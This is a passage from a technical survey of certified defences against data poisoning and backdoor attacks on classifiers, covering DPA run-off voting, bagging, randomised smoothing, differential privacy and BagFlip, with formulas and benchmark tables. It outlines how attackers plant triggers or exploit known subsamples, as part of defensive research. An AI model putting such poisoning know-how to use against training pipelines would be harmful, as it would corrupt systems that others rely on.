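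Suppose seven models vote in the first round, three for cat, two for dog, one for deer and one for bird, with the classes numbered as before. In an ordinary vote, changing one cat vote to dog makes dog win by three to two, so the certificate has radius 0. If the deer and bird models both score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by five to two, and one change can only narrow this to four to three. Eliminating cat in the first round also takes two changes, such as turning two cat votes into deer votes. If cat would beat deer or bird by six to one, making either of them beat cat in the run-off takes at least three changes. The run-off certificate therefore has radius 1.

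The same approach works on top of Finite Aggregation, where the amount by which changing one part can reduce a vote gap depends on how the models trained on that part vote. The first round is the difficult step because the attacker must split their effort between two challengers and each part affects several models. Rezaei and colleagues get a lower bound on the number of changes by adding the winner's gaps over the two challengers. Changing the vote of a model that chose the winner can reduce this total by three, and changing the vote of a model that chose a class outside the contest can reduce it by one. They also compute a bound for each challenger alone and use the largest of the three.

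Run-Off Election needs no additional training, so the comparison with DPA uses identical models. Its largest gains in certified accuracy over DPA were 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB. These figures come from the tables in *Run-Off Election*, whose text gives lower ones for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. When applied to Finite Aggregation, the run-off improved certified accuracy by as much as 4.79, 4.73 and 3.54 points on the same three datasets, respectively.

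The gains from the run-off tend to come at large attack sizes, where those of Finite Aggregation fade. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, DPA with a run-off and Finite Aggregation with d = 32 both have a certified accuracy of about 36% at 15 changes, though DPA with a run-off needs only one thirty-second of the training. At 20 changes it leads by 21.30% to 19.93%, while at 5 changes Finite Aggregation leads by 61.31% to 59.80%. The run-off can also reduce accuracy slightly when attacks are small, because it lets models that have learned little about the input influence the result. On GTSRB with k = 100, it lowered certified accuracy at 5 changes from 46.16% to 46.09%.

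### Boosted DPA and the gains of 12 to 27 points

The abstract of *Run-Off Election* reports improvements of "around 12%-27%" over Finite Aggregation, the previous state of the art. Most of this comes from a different change, which Rezaei and colleagues call boosted DPA and credit to an anonymous reviewer. For each of the k parts, the defender trains d models on the same data with different random seeds and averages their scores. The average acts as a base classifier with one vote.

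Each part still has one vote, so the certificate works as before. Like Finite Aggregation, the method takes d times as much compute to train as DPA. Averaging removes some of the randomness of training and makes each vote more accurate, so the votes agree more often and the margins grow. This can help even when the vote is so nearly unanimous that Finite Aggregation helps little.

The largest gains over Finite Aggregation, for boosted DPA with a run-off, break down as follows:

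| Data set | k | d | Changes | Finite Aggregation | Boosted DPA | Boosted DPA with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 16 | 500 | 31.97% | 41.32% | 44.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 20 | 19.93% | 46.95% | 47.61% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 16 | 22 | 35.54% | 48.61% | 49.33% |

The run-off adds 3.49 points on MNIST and less than one point on the other two datasets. Across all settings, it adds at most 3.70 points to boosted DPA.

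The 27.68-point gain on CIFAR-10 needs caution because it depends on a single setting. With d = 16, boosted DPA certifies 25.97% of the images at 20 changes, and doubling d to 32 raises this to 46.95%. Doubling d has no similar effect elsewhere. On GTSRB with k = 50, going from d = 16 to d = 32 moves certified accuracy at 20 changes from 56.71% to 57.41%, and on CIFAR-10 with k = 250, going from d = 8 to d = 16 hardly changes the results. Averaging 32 networks instead of 16 should not have such a large effect, and the paper gives no explanation. Without this setting, the largest gain on CIFAR-10 is about 8 points.

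The methods compare as follows with d = 16. Entries are certified accuracies in per cent, and "RO" means the defender adds a run-off.

| Data set (k) | Changes | DPA | DPA + RO | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation + RO | Boosted DPA | Boosted DPA + RO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1,200) | 300 | 77.12 | 79.43 | 78.91 | 80.26 | 80.23 | 81.75 |
| CIFAR-10 (50) | 10 | 46.44 | 49.09 | 48.85 | 51.18 | 50.94 | 52.71 |
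| CIFAR-10 (50) | 20 | 19.36 | 21.30 | 19.90 | 22.08 | 25.97 | 27.47 |
| CIFAR-10 (250) | 20 | 34.01 | 37.90 | 37.56 | 40.71 | 36.41 | 39.50 |
| CIFAR-10 (250) | 50 | 13.55 | 17.53 | 15.79 | 20.52 | 16.55 | 19.83 |
| GTSRB (50) | 20 | 49.12 | 51.34 | 47.52 | 50.33 | 56.71 | 57.97 |
| GTSRB (100) | 20 | 22.84 | 26.86 | 25.96 | 28.92 | 27.50 | 30.60 |
| Training cost relative to DPA | | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

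A defender who can do only as much training as DPA needs should add the run-off, unless they expect very small attacks. With sixteen times as much training, boosted DPA with a run-off is usually the better choice, though Finite Aggregation with a run-off is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 with k = 250. The choice of k matters more than the choice of method. At 20 changes on CIFAR-10, plain DPA with k = 250 beats every method in the table with k = 50.

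### The best published results and work since 2023

For attacks that may insert and remove examples, the 2023 results still appear to be the best published for deterministic votes on these three data sets. In April 2026 Mohgaonkar and colleagues named DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election as the state of the art against general poisoning. On MNIST and GTSRB, boosted DPA with a run-off has the highest certified accuracy at larger attack sizes, while at small sizes the leading methods are within a percentage point of each other. It also has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 20 changes, because of the unexplained d = 32 result. At 40 and 50 changes, Finite Aggregation with a run-off (k = 250, d = 16) is best, with 26.38% and 20.52%.

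These records leave out the models that Wang and colleagues trained with AutoAugment for the lethal dose paper, which improved plain DPA more than most of the new voting rules do. They also ran DPA with models that compare simple edge features of images and abstain when no training image is close enough. With these models, DPA matched a nearest-neighbour defence that had previously tolerated far more poison than DPA where low clean accuracy was acceptable. A run-off can be added to any models that score all the classes, so it could be combined with these improvements.

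Newer work has mostly tightened the certificate for a given vote or extended it to new tasks, without changing the voting rule. EnsembleCert, the label-flip method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues from the previous section, uses the number of flips needed to change each model's vote. The attacker chooses a final vote for each model, and each choice requires a certain number of flips, which is zero if the vote stays the same. The certificate is one less than the smallest total number of flips that changes the result.

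Finding that total by trying every combination of votes would take far too long. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the fewest training changes that let some rival overtake the current winner. If a third class ends up winning instead, making that class win takes no more changes. The task is then a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks an option from each of several groups to get the lowest total. For each rival class, the computing time grows with the square of the number of models. If one training change is enough to change any model's vote, the result is DPA's certificate.

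Using few parts helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With strong regularisation, EnsembleCert certified a median of 356 label flips on MNIST with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. It also improved the certificates of ordinary finite-width networks and of linear classifiers when the number of parts was small or moderate. All these results are for label flips, so they do not replace the records for insertions and removals.

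Other recent work considers many test inputs at once, which allows stronger guarantees because the best parts to poison for one input may be useless for another. The Finite Aggregation paper by Wang and colleagues had already measured this effect for a single change by trying every part in turn. With DPA and 50 parts on CIFAR-10, at least 68.79% of predictions stay correct under any one change, compared with 67.85% when the worst change is chosen separately for each input. For larger attacks, this approach would require trying every combination of parts.

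*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* includes a collective certificate for DPA, which bounds the share of inputs in a group whose predictions stay correct when one attacker has a fixed total budget. In a student project at Imperial College London, Siu Pei Ooi formulated the search for the worst attack on several inputs as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The formulation also covers Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election.

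## Voting over random subsamples

Training more models in DPA leaves less data for each. Bagging trains each model on its own random subsample of the whole training set, so the defender can choose the subsample size and the number of models separately. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996, and it is usually used to reduce overfitting. Jia and colleagues proved in a 2021 AAAI conference paper that it also certifies predictions against insertions, removals and replacements, whatever learning algorithm trains the models.

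### The ideal vote

Let N be the size of the training set and s the size of a subsample. (Jia and colleagues write k for the subsample size, but in DPA k is the number of parts.) To build one model, the defender draws s training examples at random with replacement. For a given test input, each class has some probability of being the model's prediction. The ideal ensemble returns the class with the highest probability, p₁. Let p₂ be the runner-up's probability and g = p₁ − p₂ the vote margin.

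These probabilities cover all the randomness in building a model, including the draw of the subsample, the initial weights and the order of the examples. The defender therefore does not need the fixed seeds and sorted examples that DPA requires. As with DPA, a model may depend on the training data only through its own subsample, so the defender cannot rescale images with constants computed from the full training set.

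### How far poison can move the vote

With five emails and subsamples of two, the spam filter has 5 × 5 = 25 equally likely draws. If a spammer replaces one email, 4 × 4 = 16 of the draws miss it and produce the same models as before, while the other nine may produce any model. If 23 draws originally led to a vote for spam and two to a vote for not spam, then in the worst case all nine affected draws switch from spam to not spam, and spam still wins by 14 to 11. If the original vote had been 21 to 4, the same attack could have made spam lose by 13 to 12.

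The general argument for replacements is the same. A subsample misses all r replaced examples with probability q = (1 − r/N)^s. At worst, the attack moves a share 1 − q of the votes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin g by 2(1 − q). The prediction is safe if g is larger than 2(1 − q).

Removals are easier to withstand, because the attacker can take votes from the winner but cannot add data that creates votes for the runner-up. Sampling from the reduced set is like sampling from the original set and discarding every subsample that contains a removed example. In the worst case, all the discarded subsamples had voted for the winner. The winner then loses a share 1 − q and the runner-up gains nothing, so g only has to exceed 1 − q.

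With insertions, all the original subsamples remain possible but account for a smaller share of the draws. The other subsamples contain inserted examples, and in the worst case they all vote for the runner-up. Solving each condition for r gives three formulas. The last column gives their values for MNIST, with N = 60,000, s = 100, 90% of the votes for the winner and 10% for the runner-up.

| Attack | Safe for every r below | Radius in the example |
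|---|---|---|
| Replacements only | N(1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) | 305 |
| Removals only | N(1 − (1 − g)^(1/s)) | 957 |
| Insertions only | N((1 + g)^(1/s) − 1) | 353 |

At about 958 removals, 80% of the original subsamples contain a removed image. If all of those subsamples voted for the winner, the vote among the remaining 20% is tied. Replacements can produce a tie when only 40% of the subsamples contain a poisoned image, because each of those can switch a vote from the winner to the runner-up.

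An attacker may also mix the three kinds of change. For this case, Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Here the distributions are those of subsamples drawn from the original set D and from the altered set D′. The lemma identifies the worst learner for the defender. With this learner, the winner's votes come first from subsamples that are possible under D but impossible under D′, namely those with a removed example. The attack eliminates these votes, so the winner keeps only the remainder, which come from subsamples that both sets can produce. The runner-up loses no votes and gains one from every subsample that contains a new example.

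If D′ has N′ examples and shares m of them with D, the prediction is safe when

(N′/N)^s − 2(m/N)^s + 1 < g.

The certified radius is the largest r for which this holds for every D′ within distance r in the bagging count. For any r that bagging can certify, the hardest D′ has the same size as D, so pure replacement is the worst attack. The first formula in the table is therefore also the certificate against arbitrary attacks, which is why Jia and colleagues' curves for replacements alone and for all attacks coincide.

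### Which formula applies after an attack

The general certificate works in both directions, but the formulas for pure insertion and pure removal do not. Suppose a company has 60,000 images, suspects that an attacker inserted some of them, and wants to know whether the clean set would have produced the same prediction. It would have to remove images to get from its current data to the clean set, so it needs the removal formula, which covers 957 images in the example. The insertion formula, which covers 353, gives the number of future insertions the prediction would survive if the company's current data are clean and it later retrains. A company that suspects someone has removed data needs the insertion formula, because it would have to add images to get back to the clean set.

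### Why the bound is tight

Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities alone. For any attack size above the certified radius, they construct a learning algorithm that matches the observed probabilities, and a poisoned training set on which the winner loses or ties. The algorithm votes for the winner when its subsample contains an example the attacker will remove, and for the runner-up when it contains one of the attacker's new examples.

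Real neural networks do not behave like this, but the defender can prove a larger radius only with facts about the learner, like those Mohgaonkar and colleagues use for label flips in partition ensembles.

The bound also rules out certificates for bagging in its classical form, where each subsample is as large as the training set. About 63% of such subsamples contain any given example, so replacing one example could shift the margin by up to 126 percentage points, which exceeds the maximum possible margin of 100. To certify even a single replacement, s must be below about 69% of N, and useful certificates need far smaller subsamples.

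### Estimating the vote

The defender trains T models on T random subsamples and treats their votes as a poll of the ideal ensemble. Each model votes for a given class independently and with the same probability, so the number of votes for that class follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into a limit on the true probability without relying on a normal approximation. The procedure has four steps:

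1. Count the votes v_j for each class j.
2. Compute a lower limit for the leading class and an upper limit for every other class.
3. Take the highest of those upper limits as the limit for the runner-up, or use 1 minus the winner's lower limit if that is smaller.
4. If the winner's lower limit is above the runner-up's upper limit, put the two limits into the formula in place of p₁ and p₂. Otherwise abstain.

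With c classes, e test inputs and a total error probability α, each limit is allowed to be wrong with probability α/(ce). The lower limit is the α/(ce) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters v₁ and T − v₁ + 1, where v₁ is the winner's vote count. The upper limit for class j, which has v_j votes, is the 1 − α/(ce) quantile with parameters v_j + 1 and T − v_j. (Jia and colleagues print the parameters as v_j and T − v_j + 1, which give the upper limit for v_j − 1 votes.) Dividing α this way keeps the chance that at least one certificate is wrong at or below α, even though the same T models serve all test inputs. A deployed system that keeps receiving new inputs has to divide α among more and more of them.

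The polling error matters most when there are few models. With s = 100 on MNIST, ten classes, 10,000 test inputs and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives the following certificates:

| Models, all voting alike | Lower limit for the winner | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.2% | 241 |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 393 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 412 |
| Every possible subsample | 100% | 414 |

Increasing the number of models from 100 to 1,000 adds 152 to the radius, but increasing it further to 10,000 adds only 19. Dividing the error probability among many test inputs reduces the radius only slightly. With 1,000 models, the radius is 393 when the defender certifies 10,000 inputs and would be 403 if the defender certified only one.

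The procedure abstains when the vote is close. With two classes, the winner needs roughly 590 of 1,000 votes for the procedure to return an answer. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error, even at attack size 0.

### Published results

Jia and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Their best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at 100 poisoned examples, with 1,000 models, s = 100 and α = 0.001. Bagging counts each replaced image as one poisoned example, so this result covers the replacement of any 100 training images.

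They also varied the settings one at a time, from defaults of s = 30 on MNIST and s = 500 on CIFAR-10. Larger subsamples gave higher accuracy without poison, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the attack grew. More models helped, and so did a larger α, though α made little difference. The formula accounts for the effect of subsample size:

| Data set | Subsample size | Margin needed for 10 changes | Margin needed for 100 changes | Highest possible radius with 1,000 models |
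|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 1.0 points | 9.8 points | 1,300 |
| MNIST | 100 | 3.3 points | 30.7 points | 393 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4.0 points | 36.3 points | 327 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19.0 points | impossible | 65 |

On CIFAR-10, the default setting cannot certify any image against more than 65 changes, even if every model votes for the same label. Smaller subsamples of s = 100 would raise this limit, but a network trained from scratch on 100 photographs learns little. Using features from a network pretrained on other images made s = 100 workable and raised certified accuracy considerably.

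Jia and colleagues compared bagging with two earlier certified defences on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images. With s = 50, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% at 50 poisoned images. The earlier methods, one based on differential privacy and one on random noise in the data, had 0%. The noise method was at a disadvantage because it certifies a number of changed values, and it has to certify 785 of them to cover a single poisoned image and its label. Both earlier methods are also much slower because they train every model on the full training set.

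### Other ways to draw the subsamples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the proof to other sampling schemes. They write δ(ρ) for the vote margin needed to withstand ρ changes. In the schemes they study, an attack changes the probability of every untouched subsample by the same factor, π. The required margin is then

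δ(ρ) = (chance that a subsample of D contains a removed example) + (1/π) · (chance that a subsample of D′ contains a new one).

For replacements, π is 1, the two chances are equal, and δ(ρ) is 2(1 − q) as before. Only q, the chance of missing all the poison, depends on the scheme. The last column below uses the 1-or-7 task with s = 10 and 800 replaced images.

| Scheme | q | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
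| With replacement: each drawn example goes back into the pool | (1 − ρ/N)^s | 94.0 points |
| Without replacement: all s examples are different | C(N − ρ, s) / C(N, s) | 94.0 points |
| Binomial selection: each example enters with probability s/N, independently | (1 − s/N)^ρ | 91.9 points |

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Binomial selection needs the smallest margin when the subsamples are small and the attack is large. In the experiment, certified accuracy reached zero at 868 changes with binomial selection, compared with 857 and 855 for sampling with and without replacement. On the full MNIST set and CIFAR-10, the three schemes performed almost identically. Binomial subsamples vary in size, but this did little harm. With a target size of ten images, more than 994 of 1,000 subsamples had more than three. The defender must fix the selection probability in advance,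 because the proof fails if an attacker can change it by altering the size of the training set.

The framework distinguishes six attackers. Three can only insert, only remove or only replace examples. Two can combine replacements with either insertions or removals, and the last can do all three. In practice these six need only three certificates. Since pure replacement is the worst attack, all four attackers who can replace examples have the same δ(ρ), and a defender gains only by ruling out replacement altogether. (Two formulas in the paper contain slips. The factor π for sampling without replacement is upside down, which does no harm when the training set keeps its size, and a term that should be 0 for pure removal appears as 1.)

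Chen and colleagues also claim a tighter certificate than Jia and colleagues' for the same sampling scheme. The certificates differ only by two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/N^s. For MNIST with s = 30, 1/N^s is below 10⁻¹⁴³, so the two certificates are the same in practice.

Their more useful contribution is a method for defenders who know that part of the training data is clean. The defender gives every model all the clean examples and draws random subsamples only from the rest. N in the formulas then counts only the suspect examples, which by itself slightly lowers the radius, but the models become more accurate and agree more often. In the experiments, more clean examples raised certified accuracy at every attack size, most of all when the subsamples were small.

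Sometimes the defender knows that an attacker can tamper with only certain classes. Chen and colleagues tested this case on MNIST, with only the 9s open to attack. An ensemble trained on random subsamples decided whether an image was a 9. If not, a single model trained on clean data decided which of the other digits it was. Poisoning cannot affect this second model, which was 99.1% accurate. The combination had a higher certified accuracy than ordinary bagging at all attack sizes.

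Very small subsamples also tend to be unbalanced, with several images of one digit and none of another. Models trained on them favour whichever class appeared most often, so their votes are spread across classes. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting the classes equally during training. The certificate still holds because the correction uses only the subsample.

### If the attacker knows the draw

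The certificate of Jia and colleagues applies to the ideal vote, so an attacker who knew which examples each model would be trained on could do more damage than the certificate suggests. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 MNIST images, the average image appears in fewer than two subsamples, but about a hundred images appear in seven or more. By replacing fewer than a hundred well-chosen images, the attacker could change the training data of over half the models, even though a unanimous vote has a certified radius of 393. The defender should therefore draw the subsamples after the data are final and keep the draw secret until then.

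*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where the subsamples are fixed and the attacker knows them. No certificate is possible once the attacker can change enough examples to alter the subsamples of more than half of the models. Finding the smallest such group of examples is computationally hard, but the defender can ensure that the group is large by limiting how many subsamples any example can enter.

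Hash bagging replaces bagging's random draw with several hash functions. Each function splits the training set into about N/s disjoint subsamples, and the defender adds functions until there are enough subsamples. For 1,000 subsamples of 100 MNIST images, two functions are enough, so each image appears in at most two subsamples and an attacker needs at least 250 insertions or removals to affect half of the models. With a single function, the method is DPA. Hash bagging lets the defender choose the subsample size and number of models freely, as bagging does, but its certificate is deterministic and so requires repeatable training.

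### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

The bound is tight for an arbitrary learner, so recent work has looked for improvements elsewhere. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same comparison of two distributions to training procedures with more complicated randomness, such as noise added at every step. These procedures rarely have a simple formula like the one for bagging, so the method instead computes a privacy profile, a curve of how far apart the outcomes from two neighbouring training sets can be. An attack of size R can consist of R insertions, R removals or any mixture, and the method computes a separate bound for each of these R + 1 cases. Taking the worst of them gives a larger certificate than one bound for all attacks of size R. Jia and colleagues similarly checked each possible size of the poisoned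 set in 2020.

Another approach is to make the models agree more. In federated learning, many clients train a model together without sharing their data, and a voting defence divides the clients into groups that each train one model. *CARVY-FL* (2026) replaces random groups with balanced ones. It uses a short training run to estimate what kind of data each client has, then groups the clients so that each group has as many kinds as possible. When the clients had data from different classes, this widened the vote margin and gave higher certified accuracy than random grouping. Such a certificate holds only if a malicious client cannot change how the others are grouped, the same condition that ruled out dealing emails into parts alphabetically.

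*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) proves that an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples can still keep majority votes, including bagging, from reaching the lowest achievable error. The proof uses a learner designed to make voting fail, and the attack works when more than half of the subsamples contain a harmful example. The result therefore does not contradict the certificates above, which apply only while the untouched subsamples can still decide the vote. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds plain subsampling of limited use in general, although earlier work showed that it is enough when the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

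## Random noise, differential privacy and backdoor triggers

Bagging protects a prediction by keeping poisoned examples out of most models. Other randomised defences give every model the whole training set but add noise to the data or to the training. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, clean and poisoned data produce nearly the same mix of models, so the vote can shift only a little. Researchers first used this technique, called randomised smoothing, to protect classifiers against altered test inputs. It is suited to defending against attacks that make small changes to many examples, and one proof can cover changes to both the training data and the test input.

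### Random labels without sampling

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an idealised vote. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this for every possible set of flips. With two classes, if a share p of these relabellings (weighted by their probability) leads to the winning class, the prediction is safe against r label flips as long as

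r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.1, the formula certifies 100 flips only if fewer than one relabelling in 10¹⁵³ disagrees with the majority vote. Polling trained models could not establish this, since 1,000 unanimous votes only show that p is above about 99%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid polling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, coded as 0 and 1, and it predicts class 1 if the sum is at least 1/2. The weights depend on the training inputs but not on their labels, so the defender computes them once. Random flips then only add or subtract individual weights. The Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the probability that the sum ends up on the other side of 1/2. This gives a guaranteed lower limit for p, which goes into the formula.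 The defender never flips a label, and the certificate is deterministic although the idea behind it is random. (The limit is not the exact value of p, so some robustness goes uncertified. A more expensive calculation that replaces the formula certifies about twice as many flips for the same p.)

The method was tested on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, using features from a network trained without images of either. On an undefended model, flipping 23 or fewer training labels was enough to change more than 99% of the test predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. On the harder data sets, less noise gave larger certificates, because even a few flipped labels made the votes much less one-sided. SS-DPA later certified more flips on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

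### Noise on the features

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add noise to the training inputs instead. They draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every pixel of every training image, train a model on the result, and repeat this up to 1,000 times. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the winner's vote share, p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the attacker adds a pattern of length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to r images, the prediction is safe when

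‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Because of the square root, halving the length of the pattern lets the certificate cover four times as many images. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 99%, p₂ = 1% and pixel values from 0 to 1, the formula covers 135 images with a pattern of length 0.1. If the pattern turns one black pixel white, its length is 1 and the certificate covers only one image. The certificate cannot cover replacing even one whole image, because two MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart on this scale.

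Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. Weber and colleagues therefore give each model its own fixed noise pattern, computed from a hash of the trained model file, and add it to every test image. The pattern depends only on the model, so the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

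The main experiments used trigger patterns of length 0.1 and tested RAB on triggered images that had fooled an undefended model. RAB certified 23–24% of these images on MNIST, about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 9–16% on ImageNette. In practice it classified about 40% of the MNIST images correctly, while a filter with no guarantee classified 57–64% correctly. The certificate compares the poisoned training set with one that has the original images but keeps the attacker's labels, so it does not cover changed labels.

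### Why noise does not cover insertion or removal

A smoothing certificate requires overlap between the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned data, meaning that some noisy dataset could come from either. Weber and colleagues prove that their condition for certification can never hold without this overlap. Flipping labels or adding noise to pixels does not change the number of examples, so a noisy version of 60,000 images can never equal a noisy version of 60,001. Inserting or removing a single example therefore eliminates the overlap. Bagging avoids this because its subsamples are the same size whatever the size of the training set. The problem also appears in the arithmetic of Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear method, where adding a training input changes the weight of every label.

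### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a published result from revealing much about any one person's data. It limits the influence of each training example, and this also limits what a poisoner can do. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one insertion or removal and any set S of possible models,

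Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ is a small probability, not a pattern of pixels. If S is the set of models that predict class c for a test input, the two probabilities are the vote shares of c before and after the change. With ε = 0.3 and a negligible δ, one change can raise a vote share of 10% to at most 13.5%.

To cover two changes, apply the definition twice, going through the training set that has only the first change:

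Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After r changes, the factor is e^(rε), and δ is multiplied by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε). Ignoring δ, the changes can at worst divide the winner's share p₁ by e^(rε) and multiply the runner-up's share p₂ by the same factor, so the prediction is safe if p₁/p₂ > e^(2rε). With ε = 0.3, a vote of 99 to 1 is safe against seven changes, and a vote of a million to one is safe against only 23. The radius grows slowly because the required ratio grows exponentially with r.

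This explains the 0% for the privacy method when Jia and colleagues compared it with bagging on telling 1s from 7s. They used ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00001, which made the method about as accurate as bagging when there was no poison. At 50 poisoned images, e^(rε) is about 3.3 million, so the guaranteed accuracy is practically zero. From 35 changes onwards, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any training procedure, private or not. With subsamples of 50, bagging can guarantee a prediction against the same attack if the vote margin is at least 35 percentage points, which almost every test image reached.

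A certificate of zero does not mean that an attack would succeed. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) attacked private models and found that they failed once the attacker could poison enough examples, but that they resisted better than the theory guaranteed, so tighter proofs may be possible.

### Tighter privacy certificates

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, were the first to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions, whereas earlier work had bounded average performance. Each training step uses a random batch that includes each example with probability q, and adds Gaussian noise to the gradient, the direction in which the model adjusts its parameters. Liu and colleagues measure privacy with Rényi divergence, which summarises how the two distributions differ over all outcomes.

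Liu and colleagues also treat r poisoned examples as a single one that enters a batch with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r, which replaces the chain of r separate steps. For q = 0.256% and r = 100, this probability is 22.6%. They report certificates more than twice as large as those of earlier methods, including DPA and bagging, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

That claim is now in doubt because, according to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, the shortcut ignores how the attacker's influence grows with the number of poisoned examples. Each example can move the gradient by a limited amount, but two in the same batch can move it twice as far. In the example above, about 3% of batches contain at least two poisoned examples, and training uses thousands of batches. The 2026 paper derives a corrected version of the Rényi bound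 and a stronger bound from privacy profiles, which is the best possible for this kind of training without further facts about the model. Estimating the vote shares still requires training many models, as with bagging.

### What a trigger adds

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni give an example of a backdoor in malware detection. An attacker adds a particular line of code to harmless programs in the training set, so that the detector learns to associate the line with safety. The attacker then puts the same line into malware.

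Suppose a DPA ensemble of 50 detectors classifies the original malware as dangerous by 45 votes to 5, which gives a radius of about 20. If the attacker inserts ten poisoned programs, at least 40 detectors are unchanged, and so are their votes on the original malware. But the attacker submits a different file, which contains the extra line, and the certificate does not limit how that line affects an unpoisoned detector.

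The defender can compute a new certificate for the altered file, but a large radius shows only that a small amount of poison did not determine the prediction, which could still be wrong. RAB's guarantee has the same limit because it compares predictions for the same triggered input under two training sets. Full protection against a backdoor requires a model trained on poisoned data to give the triggered input the same prediction that a model trained on clean data gives the clean input.

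One way to get it is to add noise to the test input of a DPA ensemble. The 2026 privacy paper proves a certificate for this combination. Suppose the k models vote on inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a share p of all votes over models and noise goes to the winner. After R insertions or removals and a trigger of length t, the winner's share is at least

(1 − R/k) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − R/k)/(1 − R/k)) − t/σ).

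In the worst case, R models that always voted for the winner are lost, and the trigger then reduces the winner's share among the remaining models. The prediction is safe while the result is above one half. For k = 100 and p = 95%, the limits are:

| Insertions or removals | Trigger length must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.45σ |
| 30 | 0.90σ |
| 40 | 0.42σ |
| 45 | no trigger covered |

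A substitution counts as one change in the theorem but should count as two under DPA. The defender has to estimate p from random noise, so the certificate is probabilistic even if training is deterministic.

### Subsampling with noise

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomly changed the features and labels of the full training set and the features of the test input. It showed that smoothing can cover backdoors in principle but found the certificates of limited use. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni’s *BagFlip* (2022) combines this noise with bagging. Each model trains on a random subsample in which every feature keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise changes to another value at random. BagFlip applies the same noise to the test input, and to the labels if the attacker may change them.

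The certificate again compares the distributions produced by clean and poisoned data. There are too many noisy subsamples to list, so BagFlip groups them by how many poisoned examples they contain and how much closer their features are to the clean version than to the poisoned one. All outcomes in a group have the same likelihood ratio, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma can be applied to the groups. Subsamples with many poisoned examples are so rare that leaving them out reduces the certified radius only slightly. On MNIST, leaving them out cut the preparation time from 85 hours to 2. Training 1,000 models took about another 16 hours.

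The following certified accuracies hold when the attacker can change one feature of the test input. In the first task, the attacker can also change one pixel or flip the label of each poisoned training example. In the other two tasks, the attacker can change only one pixel of each poisoned example.

| Task | Training data poisoned | Earlier method | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0% | 36% | 81% |
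| | 0.5% | 0% | 60% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 0% | 74.4% (RAB) | 98.0% |
| | 3% | 0% (RAB) | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0% | 0% (RAB) | 41.0% |
| | 0.2% | 0% (RAB) | 29.2% |

The earlier method in the first task is the 2020 smoothing defence. Its results come from only 100 training images, because its lookup table for the full MNIST set would take about 8,000 terabytes of memory.

BagFlip is a clear improvement, but these attacks are very limited. A typical backdoor changes both the image and the label of a poisoned example, and none of the three tests allows both changes. On the full CIFAR-10 set and on EMBER, a large malware collection, the certified radius against backdoors was almost zero even for one changed feature. The certificate also covers only modified examples, not insertions or removals.

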